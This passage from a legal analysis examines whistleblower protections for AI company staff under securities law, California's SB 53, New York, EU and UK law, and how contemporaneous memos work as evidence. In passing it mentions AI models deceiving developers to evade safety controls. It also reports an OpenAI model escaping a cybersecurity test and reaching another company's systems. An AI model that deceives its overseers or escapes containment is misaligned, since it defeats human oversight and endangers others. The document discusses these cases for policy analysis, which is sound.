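Rule 21F-17 protects communication with the SEC but doesn't mention collecting documents. Employees can argue, as with the trade-secret immunity, that they can't hand over what they haven't kept. The trial judge in the case of Charles Erhart, the bank auditor, was sympathetic to that argument. The clause that D. E. Shaw added in 2019 expressly allows staff to give regulators confidential information, "including documents", as long as no privilege or other law protects them from disclosure. An employee with such a clause in her own agreement has a stronger defense to a breach-of-contract claim than the rule alone gives her, though the company could still argue that the clause covers only documents she received in the ordinary course of her work.

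In *Vannoy v. Celanese* (2011), the Labor Department's appeals board considered the case of Matthew Vannoy, who had complained to the IRS's whistleblower programme and sent company files, including other employees' Social Security numbers, to his personal email account. An administrative law judge had ruled for the company without a full hearing. The board did not rule that Vannoy was free to take the files, but it sent the case back because whistleblower programmes rely on insiders' information and the judge had to look more closely at what he took and why.

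How an employee gets a document can also affect whether the SEC pays them an award. The agency pays 10% to 30% of the money it collects in a case with sanctions of more than $1 million. The information must be original, and it generally doesn't count if the employee got it through a communication covered by attorney-client privilege. The SEC also won't pay for information if a US court finds that the person obtained it by breaking federal or state criminal law. Breaking a confidentiality agreement isn't in itself a crime, so it doesn't trigger that exclusion, but a conviction for hacking or theft could.

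To qualify for an award, directors, senior officers and people whose main job is compliance or internal audit generally have to wait 120 days after reporting internally before they report to the SEC. They need not wait if they reasonably believe that the company's conduct will impede an investigation, for example because it is destroying records. Most safety researchers probably fall outside this group, but it may include the person who runs a company's compliance with its safety policy.

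For other employees, 120 days is a deadline. If an engineer reports to her company first and goes to the SEC within that time, the agency treats her information as though it had arrived on the day of the internal report, which keeps her ahead of anyone who contacts the SEC in between. But she must be able to show when she reported internally and what she said, and under a 90-day retention policy the company's copy would be gone a month before the deadline.

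### What happens if the company fires her?

Dodd-Frank also lets whistleblowers sue employers, including private companies, for retaliation. An employee who qualifies can go straight to federal court, usually has six years to do so, and can recover twice her lost pay, but qualifying is difficult.

Paul Somers, a vice-president at the property company Digital Realty, told senior managers that he suspected securities violations. The company fired him soon afterwards, before he had told the SEC. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Dodd-Frank did not protect him, because the Act defines a whistleblower as someone who provides information to the SEC. The SEC's rules now protect employees from retaliation only if they gave the SEC information in writing before the retaliation happened.

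The decision is a problem for an employee who wants to raise a concern with her manager first, as the right-to-warn letter and most company policies expect. If the company then dismisses her, she can't gain this protection by going to the SEC afterward. She could send the agency a short written report before she speaks to anyone at work, but many people will be reluctant to involve a federal regulator before their manager has had a chance to fix the problem.

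The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be securities fraud, several other kinds of fraud, or a breach of an SEC rule. They can report internally, to a supervisor or someone at the company with authority to investigate, or externally, to a federal agency or a member of Congress. The employee can be wrong about the law, but she must have believed that what she reported was one of those violations. If she writes only that "the filter fails half the time," she has described a danger. Adding that the company has told investors the opposite would bring her much closer to a protected disclosure.

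She would have to prove that she sent the message that gives her legal protection, and at a company where chat disappears after a week, that message may be gone before anyone dismisses her. She also has only 180 days from the retaliation to complain to the Labor Department. Somers missed that deadline, so he had no federal whistleblower claim left after the Supreme Court ruled on Dodd-Frank.

An employee who meets the deadline has a fairly favourable standard of proof. Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for the Swiss bank UBS, which dismissed him shortly after he reported that managers on the trading desk were pressing him to slant it. A jury awarded him about $900,000. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), a unanimous Supreme Court held that a Sarbanes-Oxley whistleblower must show that the report contributed to the dismissal, but need not prove that the employer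 meant to retaliate. The employer can then win only with clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the whistleblower anyway.

The ruling helps employees because evidence of a manager's motive is as easy to delete as any other message. But it did not end the case for Murray, who had lost his job in 2012. In February 2025 the appeals court threw out his verdict a second time and ordered a new trial, finding that the trial judge had described "contributing" too loosely to the jury.

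Neither Act protects a report made only to a journalist. Nicholas Tides and Matthew Neumann, auditors at Boeing, had complained internally that the company's checks on its computer systems were inadequate. They then spoke to a reporter from the *Seattle Post-Intelligencer*, and Boeing fired them for giving company information to the press without permission. They argued that a news story could prompt Congress or an agency to act. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), the Ninth Circuit rejected this argument because Congress had listed who may receive a protected report and had left out the media. Boeing could lawfully fire them for talking to the newspaper, even if it could not have fired them for saying the same things to a supervisor. An employee who, like Haugen, goes to both the SEC and a newspaper may be protected only for the report to the SEC.

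### What changes when an AI company lists its shares

The Sarbanes-Oxley protection applies to companies that have securities registered under the Securities Exchange Act or must file regular reports with the SEC, and to subsidiaries included in their accounts. US employees of Google, Meta and Microsoft have had it for years. Courts have generally refused to apply it to people who work abroad, so it probably gives little protection to Google DeepMind's staff in London.

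Two more of the leading developers came under the Act in 2026 when they went public. SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI, did so in June. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Federal law now protects an xAI engineer who tells her manager that the company has misled shareholders about a safeguard. A year earlier, when xAI was private, she would have had to write to the SEC first to be protected.

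Filing to go public is probably not enough to trigger Sarbanes-Oxley's whistleblower protection. When Anthropic (2026) announced its filing, it noted that the registration statement had not yet become effective. The act's definition of regulated companies elsewhere includes those with a pending registration statement, but the whistleblower section uses a narrower description that omits them. Staff may therefore lack this protection during the weeks when the company is writing its most detailed statements to investors and when a correction would do the most good. They can still report to the SEC, and Dodd-Frank would protect them if they report in writing.

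OpenAI's staff may be in that position for some time. Morningstar's *OpenAI joins the mega-AI lab IPO race, but timing is uncertain* reported that the company had announced a confidential filing with the SEC. OpenAI said it had not decided on timing and that "it may be a while", because some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company.

Publicly listed companies must have disclosure controls, which are procedures for recording the information that investors are entitled to and passing it to the executives who sign the company's reports. The video game company Activision Blizzard had told investors that its business depended on keeping skilled staff. In February 2023 it paid $35 million, partly because it had no adequate system for collecting complaints about workplace misconduct and judging whether investors needed to know about them. The SEC could make a similar case against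 a listed AI developer that warns investors about safety incidents but has no reliable way to collect its own engineers' reports of them. This doesn't mean the developer must save every chat. Peirce also objected in the Activision case, arguing that the SEC was using the requirement to supervise how companies are run.

Activision's separation agreements also required former staff to tell the company if the SEC asked them for information, which broke Rule 21F-17.

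Many AI staff hold a large part of their wealth in their employer's stock, which creates a new risk for them. A serious safety failure that the public doesn't know about may be material information, and an employee who sells shares while she knows about it could be liable for insider trading. A dated note recording when she learned that the filter failed would help her prove what the company knew, but it would also help the SEC prove what she knew when she sold.

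## What do laws written for AI companies add?

Securities law helps an engineer with a safety concern only if her company has misled investors. California, where many employees of the leading developers work, has a general whistleblower statute that covers reports of any suspected lawbreaking. Since January 2026 it has also had SB 53, an AI law that lets some employees report a danger even if the company has broken no law. New York, the European Union and the UK rely mainly on whistleblower laws that cover every industry, and Congress has several AI proposals before it. Nearly all of these laws protect an employee who tells somebody about a problem, but only the EU's expressly protects her for copying a document to report it.

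### California's general law

Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code protects employees who report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of a federal or state statute, or of a federal, state or local rule. Under the text on FindLaw, they can report to a government or law enforcement agency, to someone with authority over them, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The section also protects employees who refuse to take part in unlawful activity, and those whose employer punishes them because it believes they may report something. In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that the section protects a report even if the recipient already knows about the violation.

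The section doesn't cover contractors, or a danger that breaks no law, which was the gap the right-to-warn signatories complained about.

Under subdivision (g), the section also doesn't apply to an employer's action against employees who violate the confidentiality of trade secret information. Suppose the engineer sends an agency a full test report that contains trade secrets. The federal immunity should prevent the company from suing her under trade-secret law, but the company could argue that subdivision (g) leaves it free to dismiss her. A letter giving the filter's failure rate in her own words would carry less risk. The section protects "disclosing information" and doesn't mention copying or keeping anything.

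### How SB 53 widened the general law

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun training a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places further duties on "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within fifteen days of discovering it. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws.

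Breaking any of these rules violates state law, so section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports it, whatever her job. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal think tank LawAI, calls this the law's major success. The employee in Bullock and Arnold's example, whose company misrepresented tests showing that its model could carry out devastating cyberattacks, would probably be protected now. She would need to reasonably believe that the attacks could do harm on the scale the Act describes and that the model could carry them out without human supervision.

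She would still need evidence of what her managers knew. The ban on misleading statements doesn't apply to statements the company made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. If the company announced that its biology filter worked, the best evidence against good faith might be the April exchange in which the engineer told her manager that the filter failed half the time. A one-week timer would have deleted that exchange.

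An employee may not know whether her company is a frontier developer, because companies often don't publish how much computing power they used. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only OpenAI and xAI as frontier developers from public information, and only OpenAI as a large developer. More companies presumably qualify now that models have grown. SpaceX's revenue now counts towards xAI's total.

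### Which employees can report a lawful danger?

SB 53 also added section 1107.1 to the Labor Code. It protects a "covered employee" who reports a danger, whether or not the company has broken a law. This means an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Those incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, the theft of model weights that leads to injury or loss of property, and a loss of control over a model that injures or kills someone. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

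An engineer who tests a biology filter seems to fit the definition, but a colleague who builds the chatbot's payment page and happens to see her results probably doesn't. LawAI found the boundary unclear because a broad reading would cover anyone responsible for information security, while a narrow one might cover only safety team members who deal with catastrophic risks.

The covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer is creating a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, and that a catastrophic risk is the source of the danger. A risk is catastrophic if it is foreseeable and material and could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

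- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or commit what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escape the control of its developer or user

The engineer's concern about pathogens could qualify. A model that helps human criminals attack a power grid wouldn't meet the second condition, however many people the attack hurt, because humans directed it. The Act also excludes risks from information already publicly available in similar form and from lawful federal government activity. LawAI noted that a danger to 49 people would apparently be too small, and that a model might kill hundreds in separate accidents without any one of them reaching the threshold.

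A covered employee can report her concern to the Attorney General, "a federal authority", someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or fix the problem. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) pointed out that the Act doesn't make clear whether a member of Congress is a federal authority, or whether "Attorney General" means the California or the U.S. Attorney General. The section doesn't cover reports to journalists or outside researchers.

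### The anonymous channel

Large frontier developers must give covered employees a reasonable way to report anonymously inside the company. They must send the person who reported a monthly update on the investigation, and share reports and responses with their officers and directors at least once a quarter. They don't have to share a report with an officer or director accused in it.

The channel could later help prove that the board knew about a problem. But the Act doesn't specify how long the company must keep the reports or its replies.

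Employees also have reason to doubt that the channel is anonymous. If only a small safety team can use it, managers may easily guess who wrote a report, and LawAI observed that the Act doesn't expressly forbid them to find out. LawAI also found that an employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that a danger exists, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. Someone who reported honestly on thin evidence could therefore have no claim under section 1107.1 if the company identified and punished her.

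SB 53 contains one rule about preserving records. A developer may redact its published safety documents to protect trade secrets or public safety, but must keep the unredacted information for five years. If the company blacked out the filter's failure rate in a published report, it would have to keep the figure. The rule doesn't cover the messages in which staff discussed the figure.

### What can a covered employee win?

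SB 53 sets much the same burden of proof as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. A covered employee must show only that her report contributed to her punishment, and the company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway.

She can also ask for a temporary injunction while the case continues. According to section 1107.1 on FindLaw, she only needs to show reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred. The judge must also consider whether refusing the injunction would discourage her colleagues from using their rights. An appeal doesn't suspend the injunction. If the judge ordered the company to reinstate her, she might regain access to the systems that hold the evidence.

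The section provides for legal fees but doesn't list back pay or other damages. Luskin expected this omission to cause more litigation. Section 1102.5 allows a penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation, payable to the employee. LawAI considered that far too little to deter a company with revenue above $500 million.

SB 53 leaves a dismissed employee's other remedies intact, and California courts let people sue over a dismissal that violates public policy. Luskin argued that this gives AI staff significant rights without SB 53's high thresholds. The claim has to rest on a policy found in existing law. In *Green v. Ralee Engineering* (1998), an inspector lost his job after complaining that his employer was shipping defective aircraft parts. The state Supreme Court let him sue because federal regulations required safe parts. SB 53 may provide such a policy for AI employees.

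### Does SB 53 protect copying?

Like section 1102.5, SB 53 protects disclosing information and doesn't mention documents. A company may not enforce a policy or contract that "prevents a covered employee from disclosing" a danger. The company would argue that a ban on copying files doesn't do this, since the employee can still describe what she saw. She could reply that if the company deletes its messages after a week and forbids copies, she can offer only an account that nobody can check. The Act directs courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes, which helps her, but her argument is untested.

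A covered employee is in a better position if the dispute is about handing over trade secrets rather than copying them. Section 1107.1 has no counterpart to subdivision (g). The legislature evidently expected employees' reports to contain trade secrets, because it exempted the reports from public-records requests and told the Attorney General to consider trade secrets before passing the reports on. The employee therefore has a good argument that a company can't dismiss her merely because her report included a trade secret.

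### The dispute over the late amendments

Early drafts of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. Winshell, writing for the San Francisco Public Press, traced most of the narrowing to changes made between 2 and 5 September 2025, shortly before the final votes. A spokesman for Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, said the changes followed talks with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics, according to an earlier Public Press report. Wiener's office wouldn't identify who had asked for which changes.

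Some of the bill's early supporters were disappointed. The Signals Network, a non-profit that supports whistleblowers, called the narrower definition "concerning". A panel of AI experts convened by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended protecting contractors and third parties as well as all employees. Developers often hire contractors to find a model's weaknesses by attacking it before release, so the change excluded some of the people most likely to discover a dangerous failure.

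Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the result. He told Winshell that if too many people had these protections, more of them might use them unfairly against companies, and that his group took the developers' concerns about trade secrets seriously. LawAI saw another advantage, because the staff who handle these risks are likely to make better-informed reports.

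Gandhi's concern is reasonable, but the Act already addressed much of it. It protects only reports made to officials or people inside the company, and the public can't obtain those reports through records requests. A contractor's confidential report to the Attorney General would not by itself give a competitor anything.

The Act also protects a covered employee who reports a danger before it causes harm. Winshell concluded that it generally protects people only after harm has occurred, but that reading is too narrow. Most of the listed critical safety incidents involve actual harm, but the list defines who counts as a covered employee, not what she may report. She may report a danger "resulting from a catastrophic risk", which is one that hasn't yet caused the harm. She needs reasonable cause for her belief, but she doesn't have to be right.

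Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, said employees would need "a crystal ball" to know whether they were protected. She overstated the burden of proof, but she was right that it would be hard to know. An engineer can much more easily measure how often a filter fails than estimate how many people might die as a result.

### The first year

There is very little evidence of how employees have used SB 53. The Attorney General must publish anonymised information about their reports every year, but the first publication isn't due until January 2027, and outsiders can't yet tell whether employees have made any reports. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, described the Act as a way to produce evidence about AI risks for future policy, and employee reports were supposed to supply some of that evidence. No court is known to have decided who counts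 as a covered employee.

### New York's general law is broader

New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, has no separate system for whistleblowers. Winshell reported that the act's sponsors relied on the state's existing protection. That protection, section 740 of the New York Labor Law, covers people working in any industry. The state strengthened it in January 2022.

Section 740 protects current and former employees and individual contractors who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law, or an employer activity that poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". They don't have to estimate deaths or property damage. They may report to a supervisor or a public body, which includes agencies, courts and legislators. An employee who wins her case can get her job back, lost pay and, if the retaliation was wilful, malicious or wanton, punitive damages.

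Under section 740, an employee must normally make a good-faith effort to tell her supervisor before going to a public body. She can skip that step if she reasonably believes that telling the supervisor would lead to the destruction of evidence. An engineer who has seen her manager shorten the timer on a group chat after a complaint could use that exception. The section protects reporting and objecting but gives no express right to copy files, and it is unlikely to help someone who works in San Francisco.

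### The federal bills

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, S. 1792, would apply a similar standard nationwide. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it with two other Republicans and three Democrats.

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report any violation of federal law connected with AI, a security lapse that might let someone steal advanced AI technology, or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Permitted recipients include regulators, law enforcement agencies, any member of Congress, and people inside the company with authority to act.

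SB 53 uses almost the same words, "specific and substantial danger", but adds that the danger must result from a catastrophic risk, which brings in the 50-person and $1 billion thresholds. Federal employees have worked under the simpler standard for decades, and Sayidali and colleagues noted that courts haven't required them to predict a catastrophe. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), a federal appeals court ruled for the chief of the US Park Police, who had warned in a newspaper interview that too few officers were patrolling a busy parkway. Courts consider how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. A measured failure rate would help an engineer on all three points more than a general fear about future models.

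Sayidali and colleagues gave an example from 2026, when an OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An employee who had foreseen this might have struggled to show that she expected more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Under the federal bill, she would only have needed to reasonably believe that there was a substantial and specific danger and that the company had failed to respond properly.

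Some of the bill's supporters worry about requiring the second of those beliefs. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, argued that no comparable federal law requires this, and that a company could use any response, however superficial, as a defence. The reasonable-belief standard reduces the problem, because the employee wouldn't have to prove that the response was inadequate. But she would need to show what she knew of it. The manager's reply that the launch date wouldn't change would be excellent evidence if a record of it survived.

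Gitau and colleagues also criticised the bill for leaving out violations of state AI laws, so someone who reported that a company had broken only SB 53 would get no federal protection. The bill would also not cover researchers at independent testing organisations who had no contract of their own with the developer.

An employee would first complain to the Labor Department, and could go to federal court if the department hadn't decided within 180 days. She could do this even if she had agreed to go to arbitration first. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation including legal fees.

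The bill protects "any lawful act" done in providing information. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act has similar wording, and in Matthew Vannoy's case the Labor Department's appeals board asked whether the way he had transferred his employer's files was lawful. The phrase could therefore cover copying some documents, but the employee would first have to defend the copying as lawful, and the company would argue that it broke her confidentiality agreement or trade-secret law.

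PolicySoup's bill-tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, still listed S. 1792 in committee in July 2026. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version of the defence bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). But proposing an amendment doesn't make it part of the bill, and the whistleblower protections are not known to have become law by early December. Any bill Congress hasn't passed lapses when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

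The Great American AI Act, a broader bipartisan draft, also has whistleblower provisions, though Sayidali and colleagues considered Grassley's bill the strongest proposal. The broader draft could also remove some of the protection employees already have. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, apparently the same one, that would override state AI laws for three years. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. If the final text overrode SB 53's duties on developers, California employees could lose section 1107.1 and no longer have violations of those duties to report.

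### European law protects some copying

Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the EU AI Act has extended the EU's general whistleblower law, Directive 2019/1937, to people who report breaches of the Act. The Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents. An engineer in Dublin who reasonably believes that her company has ignored a failing biology filter could therefore report a suspected breach. The European AI Office, which supervises these developers, opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025.

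The directive protects employees, contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former staff, among others. They can report inside the company or directly to an authority, but they can go public only in limited circumstances, such as when an authority has failed to act in time or the danger is imminent. The passage in OpenAI's policy about evidence that "may be concealed or destroyed" follows the directive's wording on public disclosure.

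Under Article 21, a person who reports a breach isn't liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement if she had reasonable grounds to believe the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. She also isn't liable for how she acquired the information, unless acquiring it was "a self-standing criminal offence", such as hacking. Recital 92, which explains the article, extends this immunity to people who copy documents they have lawful access to, or remove them from the premises, even if their contract makes the documents the employer's property. Its examples include someone who looks in files she doesn't normally use for her work.

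An engineer who copied the two-page evaluation summary and sent it to the AI Office would thus have a defence against the company that American law doesn't clearly give her. But the protection covers acquiring the information she reports, so it wouldn't obviously cover copying a whole folder if she reported only one page from it. The directive also doesn't cover legally privileged or classified information. In countries where taking trade secrets can be a crime, a company might argue that the copying was an offence in itself.

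The directive also requires companies and authorities to keep a record of every report they receive, for as long as is necessary and proportionate. SB 53 has no such rule for its anonymous channel. But each member state applies the directive through its own employment law, so an engineer in San Francisco who is fired after writing to the AI Office probably can't use the directive to challenge her dismissal.

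### Google DeepMind's London staff

The UK left the EU before the deadline for adopting the directive, so Google DeepMind's employees in London rely on the Employment Rights Act 1996, which Parliament amended in 1998 to protect whistleblowers. A worker can report information that she reasonably believes is in the public interest and tends to show that "the health or safety of any individual" has been, is being or is likely to be endangered. This applies even if the company has broken no law, only one person is in danger, or the danger is outside the UK.

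The word "likely" in the Act may cause difficulty, because in *Kraus v Penna* (2003) the Employment Appeal Tribunal read it as more probable than not in a case about a suspected breach of a legal duty. A company could use that reading against a researcher who fears a disaster with a one-in-twenty chance of happening. She could answer that the Act requires only that people are likely to be in danger, not that they are likely to die.

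The Act also covers information that someone is deliberately concealing evidence of a danger or an offence. An employee who learns that managers are deleting test results to hide a danger could report the deletion itself.

Section 43J voids any clause in an agreement between a worker and her employer to the extent that it would stop her making a protected disclosure. The restrictions that Google DeepMind staff complained about in November 2026 therefore can't lawfully prevent such a disclosure, whatever their wording. They can still bind staff who want to make confidential information public without meeting the Act's conditions.

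Those conditions become stricter as the audience widens. A worker can tell her employer or a lawyer fairly freely. To tell a regulator on the government's list, she must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and that the matter falls within that regulator's work. The AI Security Institute is not known to be on the list. Telling a newspaper is usually protected only if she isn't acting for personal gain, the disclosure is reasonable, and she meets a further condition. She meets it, for example, if no regulator on the list covers the matter and she reasonably believes her employer would conceal or destroy the evidence if she told it first.

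The Act doesn't extend this protection to gathering evidence. In *Bolton School v Evans* (2006), a teacher who thought his school's new computer system was insecure broke into it to prove it, then told the school. The Court of Appeal held that the school could discipline him for the break-in, even though the law protected his disclosure. Copying a report that an engineer is already allowed to open is much less serious than hacking, but her employer could draw the same distinction between the copying and the disclosure.

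A dismissed whistleblower can ask a tribunal to continue her pay until the full hearing, but she must apply within seven days and show that she is likely to win. She would have to assemble that case after losing access to the company's systems, and even her last messages would be gone by about the deadline if they were set to delete after a week.

### The laws side by side

| Law | Who is covered | Which concerns | Which recipients | Documents |
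|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Employees | Suspected violations of law | Government agencies, managers, colleagues who can investigate | No express right to copy; exception for trade secrets |
| SB 53 (Labor Code 1107.1) | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Danger from a catastrophic risk; breaches of SB 53 | Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, covered colleagues who can investigate | No express right to copy; no exception for trade secrets |
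| New York Labor Law 740 | Employees, former employees, individual contractors | Suspected violations; substantial and specific danger to the public | Supervisors and public bodies | No express right to copy |
| S. 1792 (not law) | Employees and contractors, current and former | Federal violations; security lapses; failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers, colleagues who can act | Protects "any lawful act" in providing information |
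| EU Directive 2019/1937, with Article 87 of the AI Act | Workers, contractors, shareholders, applicants and others | Suspected breaches of the AI Act and other listed EU law | Company, authorities; the public in limited cases | Protects acquiring the reported information, including by copying, unless that was a separate crime |
| UK Employment Rights Act 1996 | Employees, agency staff and some contractors | Lawbreaking; danger to anyone's health or safety; concealment | Employer, lawyers, listed regulators; the press on strict conditions | Protects disclosure, not gathering evidence |

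## What is a memo written at the time worth as evidence?

Under nearly all of these laws, an employee who says her company punished her for a warning must prove that she made a report the law protects, that the people who punished her knew about it, and that it played a part in their decision. A contemporaneous memo, a dated account written at the time of the events or soon after, can help prove all three. Writing one also carries less legal risk than copying the company's files.

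Suppose the engineer had gone home in April and written half a page recording that she had warned her manager about the biology filter that morning, that one colleague was in the room, and what the manager had replied. In June she added that he had taken her off the project. Her notes would help prove that she raised the concern, when she raised it, who heard it and what happened next. They wouldn't prove that the filter was dangerous, but in a retaliation case she usually needs only a reasonable belief that it was. They also wouldn't prove why her manager took her off the project. To decide that, a court would look closely at the order of events.

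### Why the dates matter

In early January 2026 OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, its vice-president of product policy, after she had taken a leave of absence. She had opposed "adult mode", a plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT, which Sam Altman had announced the previous October. According to The Currency, OpenAI told her the reason was sexual discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false". TechSpot reported that OpenAI said its decision was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

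An objection in the autumn followed by a dismissal in January fits both the executive's account and OpenAI's, though Landymore, in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"*, called the dismissal "shady". A court would want to know what happened in between. The timing would help her if she had objected in October and nobody complained about her until December, but it would help OpenAI if the colleague had complained in September and the company was already investigating. In *Clark County School District v. Breeden* (2001), the Supreme Court held that it is not evidence of retaliation when an employer goes ahead with something it was already considering.

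The date of an objection can affect who has to prove what. Since 2024, section 98.6 of the California Labor Code has required employers to rebut a presumption of retaliation if they punish someone within 90 days of a protected report. If an employee is dismissed in early January, an objection made in October could fall inside or outside that period, depending on the week. The law must also protect the objection, and it probably doesn't protect opposing a lawful product on its merits.

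A human resources department normally keeps a complaint and its investigation notes for years, but the employee's objection may have been deleted when the chat expired. All the dated evidence in such a dispute could then be the company's, even if the employee's account is true.

### Why a private note is usually hearsay

U.S. Courts' *Federal Rules of Evidence* governs what a federal jury may see, and most states have similar rules. These rules generally exclude hearsay, which is a statement that someone made outside the current trial and that a party offers as evidence that it is true. The person who made it was usually not under oath, and nobody could question them about it in front of the jury.

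The engineer's note that she warned her manager is hearsay if she offers it to prove that she warned him, even if she testifies and can be questioned about it. Otherwise, people could write out their testimony before a trial and hand it to the jury. She can still describe the conversation from memory, and the jury can decide whether to believe her.

If an employee emailed her manager that a filter failed half the time, she can offer the email as evidence that she warned him. The email isn't hearsay when she uses it for that purpose, because the jury doesn't have to believe the failure rate to conclude that she warned him. It would be hearsay if she offered it to prove the failure rate itself. In court, even a short written warning to the manager is therefore worth more than a long private note about a spoken warning, provided that a copy of the written warning survives.

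The hearsay rule kept out some material in *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of betraying its non-profit mission. In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California excluded a *Wall Street Journal* article about Altman's brief removal in November 2023, and testimony quoting it, because none of the trial witnesses had written the article. She allowed lawyers to question Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, about an article Toner had co-written.

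Gonzalez Rogers also excluded a series of posts from 17 May 2024 in which a former OpenAI executive explained why he had left. She didn't name him, but the date and description fit Jan Leike's posts complaining that the company had put products ahead of safety, perhaps the best-known safety warning by anyone leaving OpenAI. Musk said he wanted the posts only to help show that he had sued in time, and the judge found them irrelevant to that.

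### Getting a note before the jury

A witness whose memory fails may look at her notes and then testify from her refreshed memory, but she can't put the notes themselves in evidence this way. If she consults them on the stand, the company's lawyers may read them, question her about them and show the relevant parts to the jury.

If reading the note doesn't bring the memory back, her lawyer can try the exception for recorded recollection. *Article VIII. Hearsay (Rules 801-807)* requires that she once knew about the matter and now can't recall it "well enough to testify fully and accurately". She must have made or adopted the note while the matter was fresh in her mind, and it must accurately reflect what she knew. Her lawyer may then read the note aloud to the jury, but the jury doesn't receive it as an exhibit unless the company offers it.

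A witness with a good memory can't use her notes in this way. A presentation by IADC, an association of defence lawyers, explains that if she could, parties would rely on statements "carefully prepared for purposes of litigation" with lawyers' help. For the same reason, a note from the evening of the meeting is much better evidence than one the engineer writes six months later, after seeing a lawyer.

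Witnesses forget, or say they do. In the New York copyright litigation against OpenAI, the company chose an employee, Vinnie Monaco, to testify for it about Project Giraffe, which concerned ways to stop its models reproducing text they had trained on. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang's *Opinion & Order re: Monaco Deposition* (2026) records that he named three colleagues and the legal team, and said he "would have to go back to meeting notes" to name anyone else. His answers included the words "don't know" more than forty times. Wang attributed this to poor preparation, made worse by more than 200 objections from OpenAI's lawyer, so he may not have been a typical forgetful witness. But a company whose own witness can't remember who worked on a project would struggle to dispute an employee's notes of who attended that project's meetings.

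If the company accuses an employee of recently inventing her account, she may also rebut the charge with an earlier note that is consistent with her testimony, provided she testifies and faces questioning. In *Tome v. United States* (1995), the Supreme Court held that the earlier statement must predate the alleged motive to lie. If the company argues that the engineer invented her warning because it fired her in July, she can rebut that with a note from April but not one from August, and the jury may treat the April note as proof of what happened. The company might then look for a motive that predates the April note, such as a poor performance review in March.

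Her manager's words are easier to get admitted as evidence than her own. A statement by a company's employee isn't hearsay when an opponent offers it against the company, as long as the employee made it while still working there and about a matter within the scope of the job. The engineer may therefore testify that her manager said the launch date wouldn't change. Gossip from someone in payroll that "everyone knew" the filter was broken probably wouldn't qualify, and neither would a former colleague's account given after he left.

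If an employee offers her note to prove what her manager said, both his statement and her written account of it need their own ground for admission under the hearsay rule. The manager's statement qualifies as a statement by the company's employee. Her note must qualify separately, either as recorded recollection or as a response to a charge that she fabricated her account.

The exception for business records seldom helps with private notes, because it covers records that an organisation makes as a regular practice, such as an automatic log of test results. A memo that one employee decided to write isn't routine. She may have more success using it to show what she believed in April, since the rules allow statements about a person's state of mind at the time.

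This matters most at a jury trial. The Labor Department's judges, who hear Sarbanes-Oxley complaints, don't apply the formal rules of evidence, and arbitrators usually don't either. An agency can open an investigation based on a note even if a jury wouldn't be allowed to see it.

### Proving that a record is genuine, or what a lost one contained

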